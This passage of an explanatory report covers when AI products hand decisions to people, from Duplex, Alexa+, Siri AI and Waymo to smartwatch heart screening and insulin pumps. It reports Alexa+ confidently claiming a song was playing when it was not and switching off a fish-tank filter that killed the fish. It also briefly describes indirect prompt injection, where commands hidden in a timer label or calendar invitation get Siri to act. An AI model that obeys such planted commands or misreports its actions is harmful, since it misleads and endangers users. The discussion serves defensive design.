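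The plaintiffs in the Amazon case argued that the company had taken valuable voice data from them without paying for it. Judge Lasnik assumed they could prove such a loss, but held that Amazon's disclosures could not have caused it, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures. He therefore did not decide whether a company owes its users anything for what it learns from them.

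The judge treated consent to deliberate requests and accidental recordings separately. He reasoned that a person who speaks to Alexa on purpose consents to being recorded, because the device cannot work without recording. But the evidence did not show that Lorlie Tesoriero, whose husband had set up the device in their home, had consented to accidental recordings made before she sued. The judge found that she had consented to those made afterwards, since she then knew such recordings happened and kept living with the device and using it.

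This reasoning concerns being recorded, which is a smaller thing to agree to than training a product. The judge also held that using a device does not bind someone to the contract its buyer accepted. A guest who asks a friend's speaker for a song, doesn't get it, and tries again has accepted no terms, but the log will attribute both attempts to the friend's account, and the system can still learn from them.

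## When a voice assistant or a driverless car hands the task to a person

Annotators and customers help a voice assistant before or after a request. Some services also use a hand-over, bringing in a person during the request because the system is unsure or stuck. Google used call-centre workers this way for restaurant bookings in 2019. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, brings in a person today when a car cannot make sense of the road. Newer assistants such as Alexa+ and Siri AI instead ask the user to confirm certain actions before carrying them out.

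### Why rare cases are hard to automate

The software needs hand-overs because engineers cannot prepare it for every odd case. There are too many, and each is too rare. In the earlier example, a thousand kinds of odd request, each turning up once in ten thousand requests, made up a tenth of the total. A team that prepares the software for ten of those kinds has dealt with only 1 per cent of the odd requests.

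Unusual requests also provide little data to learn from. A log of 100,000 requests holds perhaps thousands of examples of "stop" but only about ten of each unusual kind. Ten examples are too few even to show whether the system handles that kind reliably. A system that failed 26 per cent of the time would still get ten in a row right about once in twenty tries, so ten successes hardly rule out a failure rate that high. To rule out a rate of 12 per cent by the same standard, engineers would need 24 successes in a row, which means waiting for about 240,000 requests.

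The problem persists as a fleet grows. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in a million miles happens about four times a week across the fleet. New places also bring new kinds of problems. As the company expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

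### The hand-over rule

A person costs money and takes time, so it makes no sense to hand over every doubtful case. Suppose that the system gets a task wrong with probability p and a person gets it wrong with probability q. An error costs C, and the person's help costs h. If the system goes ahead, the expected cost is pC. If a person does the task, it is qC + h. Handing over is cheaper when

(p − q)C > h, or equivalently p > q + h/C

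Suppose a botched restaurant booking costs $20 in wasted time and goodwill, and a call-centre worker costs $2 a call and gets 2 per cent of bookings wrong. The threshold is then 0.02 + 2/20 = 0.12, so the system should hand over to the worker when its own chance of error is above 12 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of error, going ahead would cost $6 on average and handing over would cost $2.40.

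The threshold depends heavily on how much an error costs. If an error costs $2,000, the system should hand over the task once its chance of error reaches 2.1 per cent, but if an error costs $2, it should never hand over. The threshold cannot fall below q, however much is at stake, because there is no reason to hand a task to someone who is more likely to get it wrong.

All this assumes that the system has the true value of p, but in practice it has only an estimate. Imagine 1,000 bookings, 900 ordinary and 100 unusual. The system gets 2 per cent of the ordinary ones wrong and 40 per cent of the unusual ones.

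| What the system hands over | Cost of errors | Cost of staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 odd bookings | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| Nothing | $1,160 | $0 | $1,160 |
| Everything | $400 | $2,000 | $2,400 |

A system that classifies odd bookings as ordinary hands none of them to a person, and it costs nearly twice as much as it should. One that classifies every booking as risky costs four times as much. The average error rate here is 5.8 per cent, well under the threshold for handing over, so a system that used only that figure would never hand over a booking. A system has to distinguish the odd bookings from the rest, but it has the fewest examples of the odd ones.

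A rule for handing the task to a person can detect a failed search, such as Alexa's search for "maj and dragons", but not a valid forecast for the wrong city.

### Google Duplex

Google Duplex called restaurants in a lifelike voice to book tables for Google Assistant users. The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes a call to a Thai restaurant in Albany, California. The caller ID read "Google Assistant", and a man with an Irish accent asked for a table for two. When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said no. Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre.

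Google told the newspaper that people started about 25 per cent of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15 per cent of the calls that the software started. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* (2019) reports the figures the same way. Futurism, however, took the 15 per cent as a share of all calls, and Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* does not specify which is meant. People took part in about 36 per cent of all calls on the first reading and 40 per cent on the second. The newspaper's version is probably right, since Google gave it the figures, but the difference is small, and the software handled about three in five calls alone on either reading.

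The reporters' own test looked worse. They tried Duplex more than a dozen times and got four bookings, three of them made by people. Four bookings are too few to support their conclusion that the service was "still largely operated by humans". If people had started a quarter of calls at random, they would have made at least three of the four bookings about 5 per cent of the time. The calls were also not independent, because two of the three made by people went to the same Tibetan restaurant, and whatever made Google cautious on the first day probably still applied on the second.

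Google said it was being careful out of respect for the businesses. A person might call if Google was not sure that a restaurant took reservations, or if the user might be a spammer. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans (Updated)* (2019) lists some of the checks, such as whether the name on the booking sounded like a prank, the phone number was from outside the United States, or the restaurant was in a hotel. Nick Fox, the executive in charge of the assistant, told The New York Times that Google wanted to reduce human involvement slowly, because doing so aggressively could make things worse for restaurant owners.

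These checks are based on the circumstances of a call rather than the software's confidence in its own conversation, which sensibly avoids the problem of misjudging p. They also show that fluency was only part of the difficulty, because a machine that speaks perfectly will still book a table for a prankster, and the restaurant will lose the use of that table.

The Duplex figures are more than seven years old and predate assistants that run on large language models, so one cannot infer from them how often an assistant would need help with the same call today. In the one booking it made by itself, the software already handled an unexpected question about whether there would be children in the party.

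### Alexa+, Moonraker and Siri AI

A voice assistant that can order taxis and delete photos can do more damage than one that only plays music. Its maker can keep a call centre ready to take over, as Google did, or have the assistant stop and ask the user. Asking the user costs the company much less because the user isn't paid, and the user knows better than any stranger what they wanted.

Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on language models, can book an Uber, order food and make restaurant reservations. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* (2026), the technology journalist David Pogue gave it 135 tasks, many of them from Amazon's own list of things to try, and it got about half of them right. When he asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", it played two other pieces, then fell silent and told him that the song should be playing. It had his Spotify account recorded as a free one,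 which does not allow requests for particular songs. Because its reply was confident, a rule that handed the task to a person only when the software registered doubt would not have helped. It showed the opposite fault when he ordered Thai food, repeatedly asking which delivery service he preferred even after he had told it.

Half is a poor score, but it comes from one reviewer, who chose the tasks to cover the advertised features, and the Spotify fault alone spoiled several of them. Amazon told Pogue that his account did not reflect most customers' experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. Consumer Reports, whose reviewer used the product in daily life, found it much better than the old Alexa but "far from perfect".

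Pogue had to choose a type of car and confirm the trip before Alexa+ ordered his Uber. He mentions no such step for moving a meeting in his calendar, which worked well. For shopping, Amazon gives the example of a customer who hears that a laptop has dropped to a target price and tells Alexa to buy it, so the instruction is itself the approval. It is harder to decide whether actions that look harmless need approval. One tester reported that Alexa had turned off a fish-tank filter and killed the fish, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's secret 'Moonraker' project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*. Switching off a plug by mistake usually does no harm, so a rule that set C by the type of action alone would have allowed it without approval.

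Moonraker is Amazon's unreleased project to have Alexa carry out several linked actions from one request, such as "book me a ride and text my friend". Business Insider found it in internal planning documents, one of which projected more than $100 million in spending on graphics processors in 2026 and raised the possibility of delaying or scaling back the project. The published accounts do not identify which actions would need confirmation. Amazon will have to choose between one approval for the whole chain and one for each step. With a single approval at the start, the user would agree to the text before knowing whether the ride was booked. Pero (2026), in *The AI Voice Assistant Arms Race Is Far From Over*, doubts that people will trust such features if the results remain as erratic as those of current assistants.

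Apple has published more about its rules for when an assistant must ask the user. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as an assistant that can find things in a user's messages and act across apps, for example by editing and sharing a set of photos. By September it was available on iPhones running iOS 27 as a beta with a waiting list (TechRadar, *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*). In *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, two Apple engineers explain when Siri AI asks for confirmation. After the language model picks an action, and before the action runs, a separate component assesses the risk from what Apple knows about that type of action and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user approves.

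Deleting photos ranks as high-risk. Actions that send data out of the device or change shared material can also be risky. Even setting a timer can be risky, because an attacker might get the model to write an instruction into the timer's label for Siri to read later. In this kind of attack, which the engineers call indirect prompt injection, someone hides commands in material the assistant will read, such as a calendar invitation, and the model follows them. Siri may therefore ask about a timer in one context and not in another.

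Siri has no fixed list of actions that need confirmation. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions. App developers can add their own confirmations, and Apple instructs them in *requestConfirmation()* to do so before work that "might be destructive or unsafe". The system can also require the user to unlock the phone first, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

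Apple's method resembles the hand-over rule, but uses an action's side effects in place of C and the context in place of p. It has a clear advantage over a rule based on the model's confidence, because an attack that fools the model would probably leave its confidence high. The drawback is that nobody can be sure beforehand which requests will stop and wait. Apple cannot ask about everything either, because people who face too many prompts start approving them without reading them.

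### Waymo's remote staff

When a driverless Waymo taxi needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer questions but do not watch the cars continuously, and that the car's software can use or reject their answers. They may not steer or drive the cars. The exception is a US team that handles crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

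Other companies set different limits on what remote workers can do. Tesla's can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Markey's office that its staff can only offer information or advice.

In Waymo's latest published figures, from February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the remote workforce was overseas, in the Philippines. There are too few workers to be driving the cars remotely. Seventy people around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the more than 400,000 weekly rides, even without breaks. But the cars could still need help often. If an answer takes ten seconds, the workers have time for about ten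 answers per ride. US Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to tell him.

The person's answer is sometimes wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car followed the hand-over rule by referring an uncertain case to a person, but the worker gave the wrong answer.

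Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The worker was in Michigan, so the licence explanation is unlikely. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, which matters little when the car has already stopped. The office's point about the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice is stronger, because a car that requests help when it cannot resolve a situation has little basis for overruling the reply.

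Remote workers can also help after an accident. The NTSB records that when a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, a worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The pupil reported minor injuries.

The arrangement also depends on the car requesting help. If a car drives into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, it has either failed to request help or followed bad advice. If it made no request, the remote staff cannot catch the mistake, because they do not monitor cars that have not contacted them. They are in the loop only for the questions they receive.

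More staff might not be the remedy. Waymo says its cars crash less often than human drivers. If that is right, p is below q for most driving, and the rule would leave most driving to the car despite the high stakes. People would still be needed for the closures and the school buses, but they can help only if the car detects those situations.

### Hidden work and claims of autonomy

*Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019) pointed out that Google had not disclosed that people made some of Duplex's calls. A company that doesn't mention such workers has not necessarily made a false claim, since that depends on what it said about the product. "We will book you a table" is true whoever makes the call, but "our software takes the order without staff" is false if staff usually have to finish the job. Baum and Laux's test for being in the loop can be adapted here by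 asking whether the product would still do what its maker claimed if the hidden workers were gone.

Waymo can fairly claim that its cars drive themselves, but not that its service needs no people. Without remote staff, the cars would still steer and brake for themselves, but some would stop at a puzzling scene and stay there. Markey's office takes the stricter view that frequent help undermines a claim of autonomy even if no one drives remotely. This seems too strict for a claim about steering, though it is fair for a claim about how much the service depends on people. That second claim can't be settled because the companies have withheld how often remote staff help the cars.

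When Google unveiled Duplex in 2018, it demonstrated calls that the software handled and did not mention human workers. The demonstration was accurate about those calls, but viewers would naturally have taken them as typical, and a year later workers were placing a quarter of Duplex's calls. Jerry Kaplan, who lectured on AI at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was like a television advertisement in which "the footnotes contradict the marketing message".

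Presto Automation, an American company that sold a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants, went further. It claimed that its product, Presto Voice, eliminated the need for people to take orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Presto accepted a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine. This is an easy case under the test above, because most orders would have failed without the workers.

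The SEC acted because Presto had misled investors, who valued the company partly for its technology. A restaurant that buys such a system also needs to know whether its costs will fall as the software improves or whether it is paying for what is in effect a call centre. Customers who order through a loudspeaker may care, as Alexa's customers did, that a stranger is listening.

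## Why health watches leave diagnosis and action to people

Health watches are an example of AI in the loop because they issue alerts but leave diagnosis and treatment to people. One reason is that a watch cannot treat anyone. Another is that its alerts need checking, since most wearers are healthy and even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms.

### How a watch screens for atrial fibrillation

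Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that begins in the heart's upper chambers. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* (Papalamprakopoulou, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60 million people have the condition and associates it with a fivefold increase in the risk of stroke. Atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms and may come and go, so a short test at a clinic can easily miss it. The standard test is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin.

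A watch tracks the heartbeat mainly with light. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, called photoplethysmography. The watch shines a light into the skin and measures how much comes back. The amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels, so the time between peaks in the signal is close to the time between beats. Software records about a minute of these intervals in what is called a tachogram. Intervals of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79 seconds suggest a steady rhythm, whereas 0.62, 1.05 and 0.71 do not.

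Many watches can also take a simple ECG if the wearer holds a finger of the other hand against the crown for 30 seconds. The optical sensor works in the background, but the ECG requires the wearer to sit still.

A single irregular record means little, because a loose strap, a moving arm or a few harmless extra beats can produce one. In Apple's large study of its watch, the software therefore issued an alert only if at least five of six consecutive records were irregular within 48 hours. If 10 per cent of a healthy person's records looked irregular and the records were independent, the chance of at least five irregular records in six would be 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶, or about 1 in 18,000. In practice the records are not independent, because a person who has frequent extra beats will have them in one record after another. The rule also makes the watch less sensitive, because a short episode can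 end before the watch has taken enough records. Fitbit's rule was stricter and required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

### The Apple Heart Study

Stanford and Apple began the Apple Heart Study in 2017. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reported that 419,297 people in the United States took part and 2,161 of them (0.52 per cent) received an alert. The study offered those who received an alert a video consultation and mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. According to Abdelrazik and colleagues, 450 people returned patches with usable recordings, and 34 per cent of those people had atrial fibrillation.

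The study also gave a much higher figure, 0.84, for the alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. The 34 per cent covers everyone who returned a usable patch, whether or not the watch issued another alert while they wore it. The patch came by post after the first alert, so someone whose heart fibrillated on the day of the alert and then beat normally for the next two weeks would count as negative, even though the alert was right. The 0.84 covers only alerts that occurred while the person was wearing the patch, when both devices were recording at the same time.

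The chance that a first alert is correct probably lies between these two figures. The 34 per cent is probably too low because the patch missed episodes that had passed, and the 0.84 is probably too high because it includes only people who received another alert within the week, who are more likely to fibrillate often. A similar study of Fitbit devices found a wider gap. Fibrillation appeared in 32.2 per cent of the 1,057 people who returned usable patches, but the predictive value of alerts during patch wear was 98.2 per cent.

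The 450 people with usable patches were only 21 per cent of those alerted, so most people who were alerted never got an answer from the study. MacRumors reported that 57 per cent of the alerted people who answered a survey had contacted a doctor outside it. In a Chinese study of Huawei devices, which Abdelrazik and colleagues also describe, a telecare centre and a network of hospitals followed up 262 of the 424 people alerted, or 62 per cent, and confirmed fibrillation in 227 of them. The studies differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that what happens after an alert depends a good deal on whether someone has arranged for a clinic to deal with it.

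### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

The predictive value of an alert depends on how common the condition is among the people who wear the watch, as well as on the watch itself. Two measures describe the watch. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who do not. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of wearers who have the condition, then

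positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Imagine a watch with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and give it to 100,000 people.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 48% | 8% |

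The watch works equally well in both columns. Both groups get about the same number of false alerts because nearly everyone in them is healthy, but the second group has only a tenth as many real cases, so a larger share of its alerts are false. This matters for consumer watches because their owners are fairly young. The average participant in the Apple study was 41, and only 6 per cent were 65 or older.

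Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between groups. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that detected fibrillation from Apple Watch data with 98 per cent sensitivity and 90.2 per cent specificity in patients about to have their heart rhythm reset in hospital. In outpatients whose fibrillation status was self-reported, both figures fell to about 68 per cent. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, only about one in 50 alerts from such a test would be correct. In the Apple study, the predictive value was 78 per cent for people over 65, against 84 per cent overall, even though fibrillation is more common in older people, which should make their alerts more reliable. The difference could be due to chance, since the older group's figure was uncertain by 14 points either way, or to the pulse signal at the wrist, which tends to be weaker in older people.

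A second test helps a great deal. If everyone who got an alert in the example took another test with the same sensitivity and specificity, most of those who tested positive again would have the condition: 99 per cent of them at a prevalence of 1 per cent, and 89 per cent at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. This works only if the second test makes its mistakes for different reasons. An ECG does to some extent, because it measures electrical activity rather than blood flow.

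However, a watch with both sensors can perform both tests itself, and its software labels the ECG automatically, so the need for a second test is not in itself a reason to involve a clinician. The case for a clinician depends on how often that label is wrong or missing. Papalamprakopoulou and colleagues cite a study of 319 heart patients in which a cardiologist's review cut the share of inconclusive recordings from 14 to 4.1 per cent. They also caution that many accuracy figures for watch ECGs exclude inconclusive recordings, which makes the software look better than it would if those recordings were counted.

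The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) says that an irregular rhythm notification is "not synonymous with" a diagnosis, and that neither patients nor doctors should begin treatment on the basis of the app's result alone. A physician has to confirm atrial fibrillation on an ECG, either a standard 12-lead ECG or a recording of at least 30 seconds from a single pair of electrodes. The statement was partly a response to some clinicians in Japan who had been diagnosing and treating patients on the basis of inaccurate devices.

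### Trials of watch screening

The Apple Heart Study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether wearing a watch leads to more diagnoses. Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial called EQUAL, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*. They recruited 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or older with a raised risk of stroke, and gave about half of them an Apple Watch for six months. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 21 people with a watch (9.6 per cent) and 5 people without one (2.3 per cent). At that rate, one extra person would be diagnosed for every 14 who wore a watch for six months.

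TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that patients recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or got an alert, and two trained cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours. The nurses discussed suspicious recordings with a cardiologist, phoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed a problem, and left treatment to the patient's own cardiologist. The watch's software labelled at least one recording as atrial fibrillation from each of 37 patients, but only 20 of those patients received the diagnosis. Without the reviewers, the other 17 might have been told they had a heart condition that doctors could not confirm.

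A predictive value of 54 per cent seems low for patients at such high risk. One explanation is that each new recording is another chance for a mistake, and the patients sent a median of 21 each. If the software mislabelled only 0.4 per cent of normal recordings, about 8 per cent of healthy patients would have at least one false label after 21, which is close to what happened. At about 21 per patient, the nurses also had to review more than 200 recordings for every case found.

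In another randomised trial, the patients did much of this sorting themselves. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) reports on 168 people who had undergone ablation, which treats fibrillation by scarring small areas of the heart. Those with a watch took a median of 170 ECGs over a year but sent in a median of only 1.9 per cent, or about three, for review. This saves clinicians a lot of work but makes the result depend on patients' judgement about which recordings matter. These patients already knew what their condition felt like, whereas more than half of the cases discovered in EQUAL's watch group caused no symptoms.

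Even detection depends on the wearer. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a German pilot study in which stroke patients wore either an Apple Watch or another wrist device while an implanted monitor continuously recorded their heart rhythm. The wrist devices detected long episodes of atrial fibrillation better than short ones. They also detected more in patients who charged them less often, because those patients wore them for longer.

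### From diagnosis to treatment

Doctors treat atrial fibrillation partly with anticoagulants, drugs that make the blood less likely to clot. These prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so whether a patient should take them depends on more than a correct diagnosis. Suppose that an anticoagulant prevents 60 per cent of strokes and causes a serious bleed in 1 per cent of patients each year. Among 1,000 patients with a 4 per cent annual risk of stroke, it would prevent 24 strokes and cause 10 serious bleeds each year. If their risk of stroke were 1 per cent, it would prevent only 6 strokes and cause the same number of bleeds. A person who took the drug because of a false alert would risk bleeding without any benefit.

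Doctors typically recommend the drugs when the estimated risk reaches about 2 per cent a year, according to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*. They estimate this risk from a score based on the patient's age, sex and other illnesses. Software could also calculate the score if it had the medical records. It is less clear how software should weigh a stroke against a bleed for a particular patient, who may fear one much more than the other.

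It is also unclear whether finding more cases prevents strokes. All the patients diagnosed in EQUAL began taking anticoagulants, but the trial was too small to show whether this helped them, with one stroke in the watch group and none in the other. ACC's *GUARD-AF* (2024) describes a much larger trial, which assigned 11,905 people aged 70 or older to screening with a 14-day ECG patch or to usual care and found no reduction in strokes. That trial ended early because of the pandemic, and a patch worn for two weeks may miss what a watch worn for years would find. But a watch would also find more brief episodes, and nobody has established how much fibrillation a patient must have for treatment to be worthwhile. Uhe said in November 2026 that there was still no evidence that closer monitoring of stroke patients prevents further strokes.

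ACC's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening could do more good between the ages of 65 and 74 than at older ages, because bleeding is less of a danger and a stroke takes away more years of healthy life. If so, alerts are most useful at a younger age than the one at which they are most likely to be correct.

### Alerts for high blood pressure

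In September 2025, Apple added an alert for possible hypertension, or high blood pressure, to its watch. The software examines 30 days of optical sensor data for patterns in how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, but it does not measure blood pressure. In Apple's own validation study, the alert correctly identified 41.2 per cent of participants with hypertension and 92.3 per cent of those without it.

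Hypertension is far more common than atrial fibrillation, so a larger share of the alerts can be correct even though the sensitivity and specificity are both much worse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 wearers have hypertension. The watch would alert 124 of them and miss 176, and it would also alert 54 of the 700 people without it. About 70 per cent of the alerts would be correct, more than in either column of the earlier example. The main danger is false reassurance, because 176 of the 822 people who received no alert, or more than one in five, would have high blood pressure.

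Apple tells people who receive an alert to measure their blood pressure with an ordinary cuff for seven days and show the results to a clinician. The cuff is cheap and much more accurate than the watch, so there is little reason to act on the alert alone. But the 176 people the watch missed get no prompt to use a cuff, and some may put off a check-up because their watch has found nothing.

### Where the FDA draws the line

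In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates health software largely according to its intended use. A product that encourages exercise or better sleep, without claiming to detect or treat a disease, counts as a wellness product, which the agency mostly does not regulate. Under guidance from January 2026, wellness products can include a wearable that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor, as long as the maker offers the estimate only for wellness. The device may suggest that the wearer see a health professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease.

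Software that advises clinicians, known as decision support, can avoid regulation as a medical device if the clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption does not cover software that advises patients or analyses a signal from a sensor. Apple's alerts for atrial fibrillation and hypertension do both, and they name a disease, so they are medical devices and Apple needed the FDA's authorisation to offer them. The FDA regulates the software function, not the whole watch. Ikeda and colleagues point out that Japan makes the same distinction.

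These rules give companies a commercial reason to leave the diagnosis to people, because they have less to prove if they claim less. The exemption for decision support makes sense on safety grounds, because a clinician who can check the reasoning may catch a mistake. The wellness category is harder to defend on those grounds. A notice to see a professional about an unusual reading is no more accurate than one that mentions hypertension, and it leaves the wearer with less idea what to ask the doctor.

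### Devices that work through the wearer's behaviour

Some wearable devices work only if they change what the wearer does, unlike an insulin pump, which can deliver a drug by itself. *WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for small habits such as nail-biting, lip-picking and leg-shaking. The watch vibrates when it detects the habit, but the wearer has to stop the behavior.

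Habits differ so much that no company could train a model for each one, so WatchGuardian's users supply the examples. A user performs the habit for ten seconds at a time while the watch records their wrist movement. Because a few such recordings would normally be far too little data, Lei and colleagues began with a model that had learned the general patterns of wrist movement from more than 700,000 person-days of unlabelled recordings, and trained it further on labelled hand movements. They then made many altered copies of the user's examples, for instance by stretching them in time or adding noise, and used these to train a final layer that recognises the new habit. The user labels the examples, as a paid worker does for a voice assistant, but only the user can decide which movement is unwanted.

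In a test with 26 people, the system identified the habit with an average accuracy of 76.8 per cent after one example, 84.7 per cent after five and 87.7 per cent after ten. The researchers set five habits and the participants chose 12 more. Some were nearly identical, such as scratching the scalp and scratching the hair.

Lei and colleagues then tested whether the vibrations helped. Twenty-one of the participants watched videos on two days, in sessions of a little over two hours. On one day the watch vibrated when it detected the habit, and on the other it vibrated every ten minutes regardless. Video recordings showed that participants spent 64 per cent less time on the habit with WatchGuardian than in the half-hour before the reminders began, and 35 per cent less with the timed reminders. WatchGuardian sent slightly more reminders, about 12 per session against 9, but this did not appear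 to explain the difference.

The result is encouraging, but the study was small and very short. Every session included reminders, so some of the improvement in both conditions could have come from people settling down as the session went on. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and sat in a quiet room, and the researchers followed them for only ten minutes after the reminders stopped. Participants' own ratings of the habit's strength changed about equally under both systems.

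The interviews revealed more about how wearers responded to the watch. Some participants became reluctant to move, as the designers had intended. Others began to compete with the watch. One resisted the urge "just so it wouldn't catch me", which also served the designers' purpose. Another noticed that the watch missed subtle movements and experimented to find out what would set it off, but eventually lost interest in the habit too. A third, bored by the video, triggered the watch for fun. One participant stopped trusting the watch after several early false alarms and attributed its later successes to luck.

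This competition would be a problem for a commercial version that measured its success with its own sensor. A wearer who learned to bite their nails with little wrist movement would appear cured. Lei and colleagues avoided this by having people watch the videos and time the habit, but a company could hardly do that in customers' homes.

AI health coaches attempt something broader, turning data from watches, scales and phones into advice about exercise, food and sleep. The best evidence for them concerns diabetes prevention. In a trial published in 2025, Nestoras Mathioudakis of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to either an AI programme, which used an app and a connected scale, or a programme with human coaches. After a year, 31.7 per cent of the AI group and 31.9 per cent of the human-coached group had met the trial's targets for weight, activity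 or blood sugar. The software did as well as the human coaches, but about two-thirds of each group missed the targets. The trial had no group without coaching, so it could not show how many participants would have met the targets anyway.

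## Insulin pumps and what the wearer still has to tell them

An automated insulin pump treats its wearer directly, delivering a new dose every few minutes, whereas a health watch can only give advice. Most users still have to announce their meals to the pump, because food raises blood glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Several companies are now testing pumps that don't need meal announcements.

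### How the pump chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells, so they have to replace it for life. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can lower it until the person becomes confused or passes out.

An automated system consists of a sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The sensor sits just under the skin and estimates glucose every few minutes. The algorithm, which runs on the pump or a phone, uses the latest readings and recent doses to predict where glucose is heading and calculate how much insulin to give. The pump delivers that amount through a small tube under the skin, and later readings show how glucose responds. AIDANET, an algorithm from the University of Virginia, adjusts the dose every five minutes, according to TrialX.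 It makes these 288 daily adjustments without anyone's approval.

The algorithm can raise, lower or stop the steady flow of background insulin, and many systems can also give larger single doses, called boluses, to correct a high reading. Most systems rely on the wearer to announce each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, and the wearer often announces exercise too. These are called hybrid closed-loop systems, while fully closed-loop systems require no announcements. Hybrid systems have become the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, according to *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025).

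Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully closed-loop systems* that people disagree about what "fully closed loop" means. Some apply the term to any system that handles meals by itself, some only to a system whose wearer enters nothing, and some only to a system that no human oversees. According to MedTech Dive, the pump maker Insulet's definition also excludes systems that need a clinician to choose the initial settings. A trial of a "fully closed loop" may therefore have tested a pump that handles dinner by itself but still needs the wearer to tell it about a run.

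By Baum and Laux's test, the wearer of a hybrid system is in the loop for the mealtime bolus, because the pump does not give it until they announce the meal. If they forget, the pump still adjusts insulin as glucose rises, so the dose comes late, whereas a system that needed their approval would not act at all.

### Why meals are difficult

Suppose a wearer needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate then requires 60/10 = 6 units. Without insulin, the meal would raise their glucose by 6 × 40 = 240 mg/dL.

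Suppose that 40 per cent of the meal reaches the blood within an hour, 75 per cent within two hours, 95 per cent within three and all of it within four. The insulin is slower. It does 25 per cent of its work in the first hour after the dose, and has done 55 per cent after two hours, 80 per cent after three, 95 per cent after four and all of it after five. If glucose starts at 110 mg/dL, then

glucose = 110 + 240 × (share of meal absorbed − share of insulin's work done)

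The table compares an announced meal with two unannounced ones. In the middle column, the pump gives the same 6 units an hour late, once glucose has clearly risen. In the last column, it also gives 1.5 units at two hours because glucose is still high.

| Hours after eating | Announced, 6 units at once | Unannounced, 6 units an hour late | Unannounced, 1.5 extra units at two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
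| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 146 | 206 | 206 |
| 2 | 158 | 230 | 230 |
| 3 | 146 | 206 | 191 |
| 4 | 122 | 158 | 125 |
| 5 | 110 | 122 | 74 |
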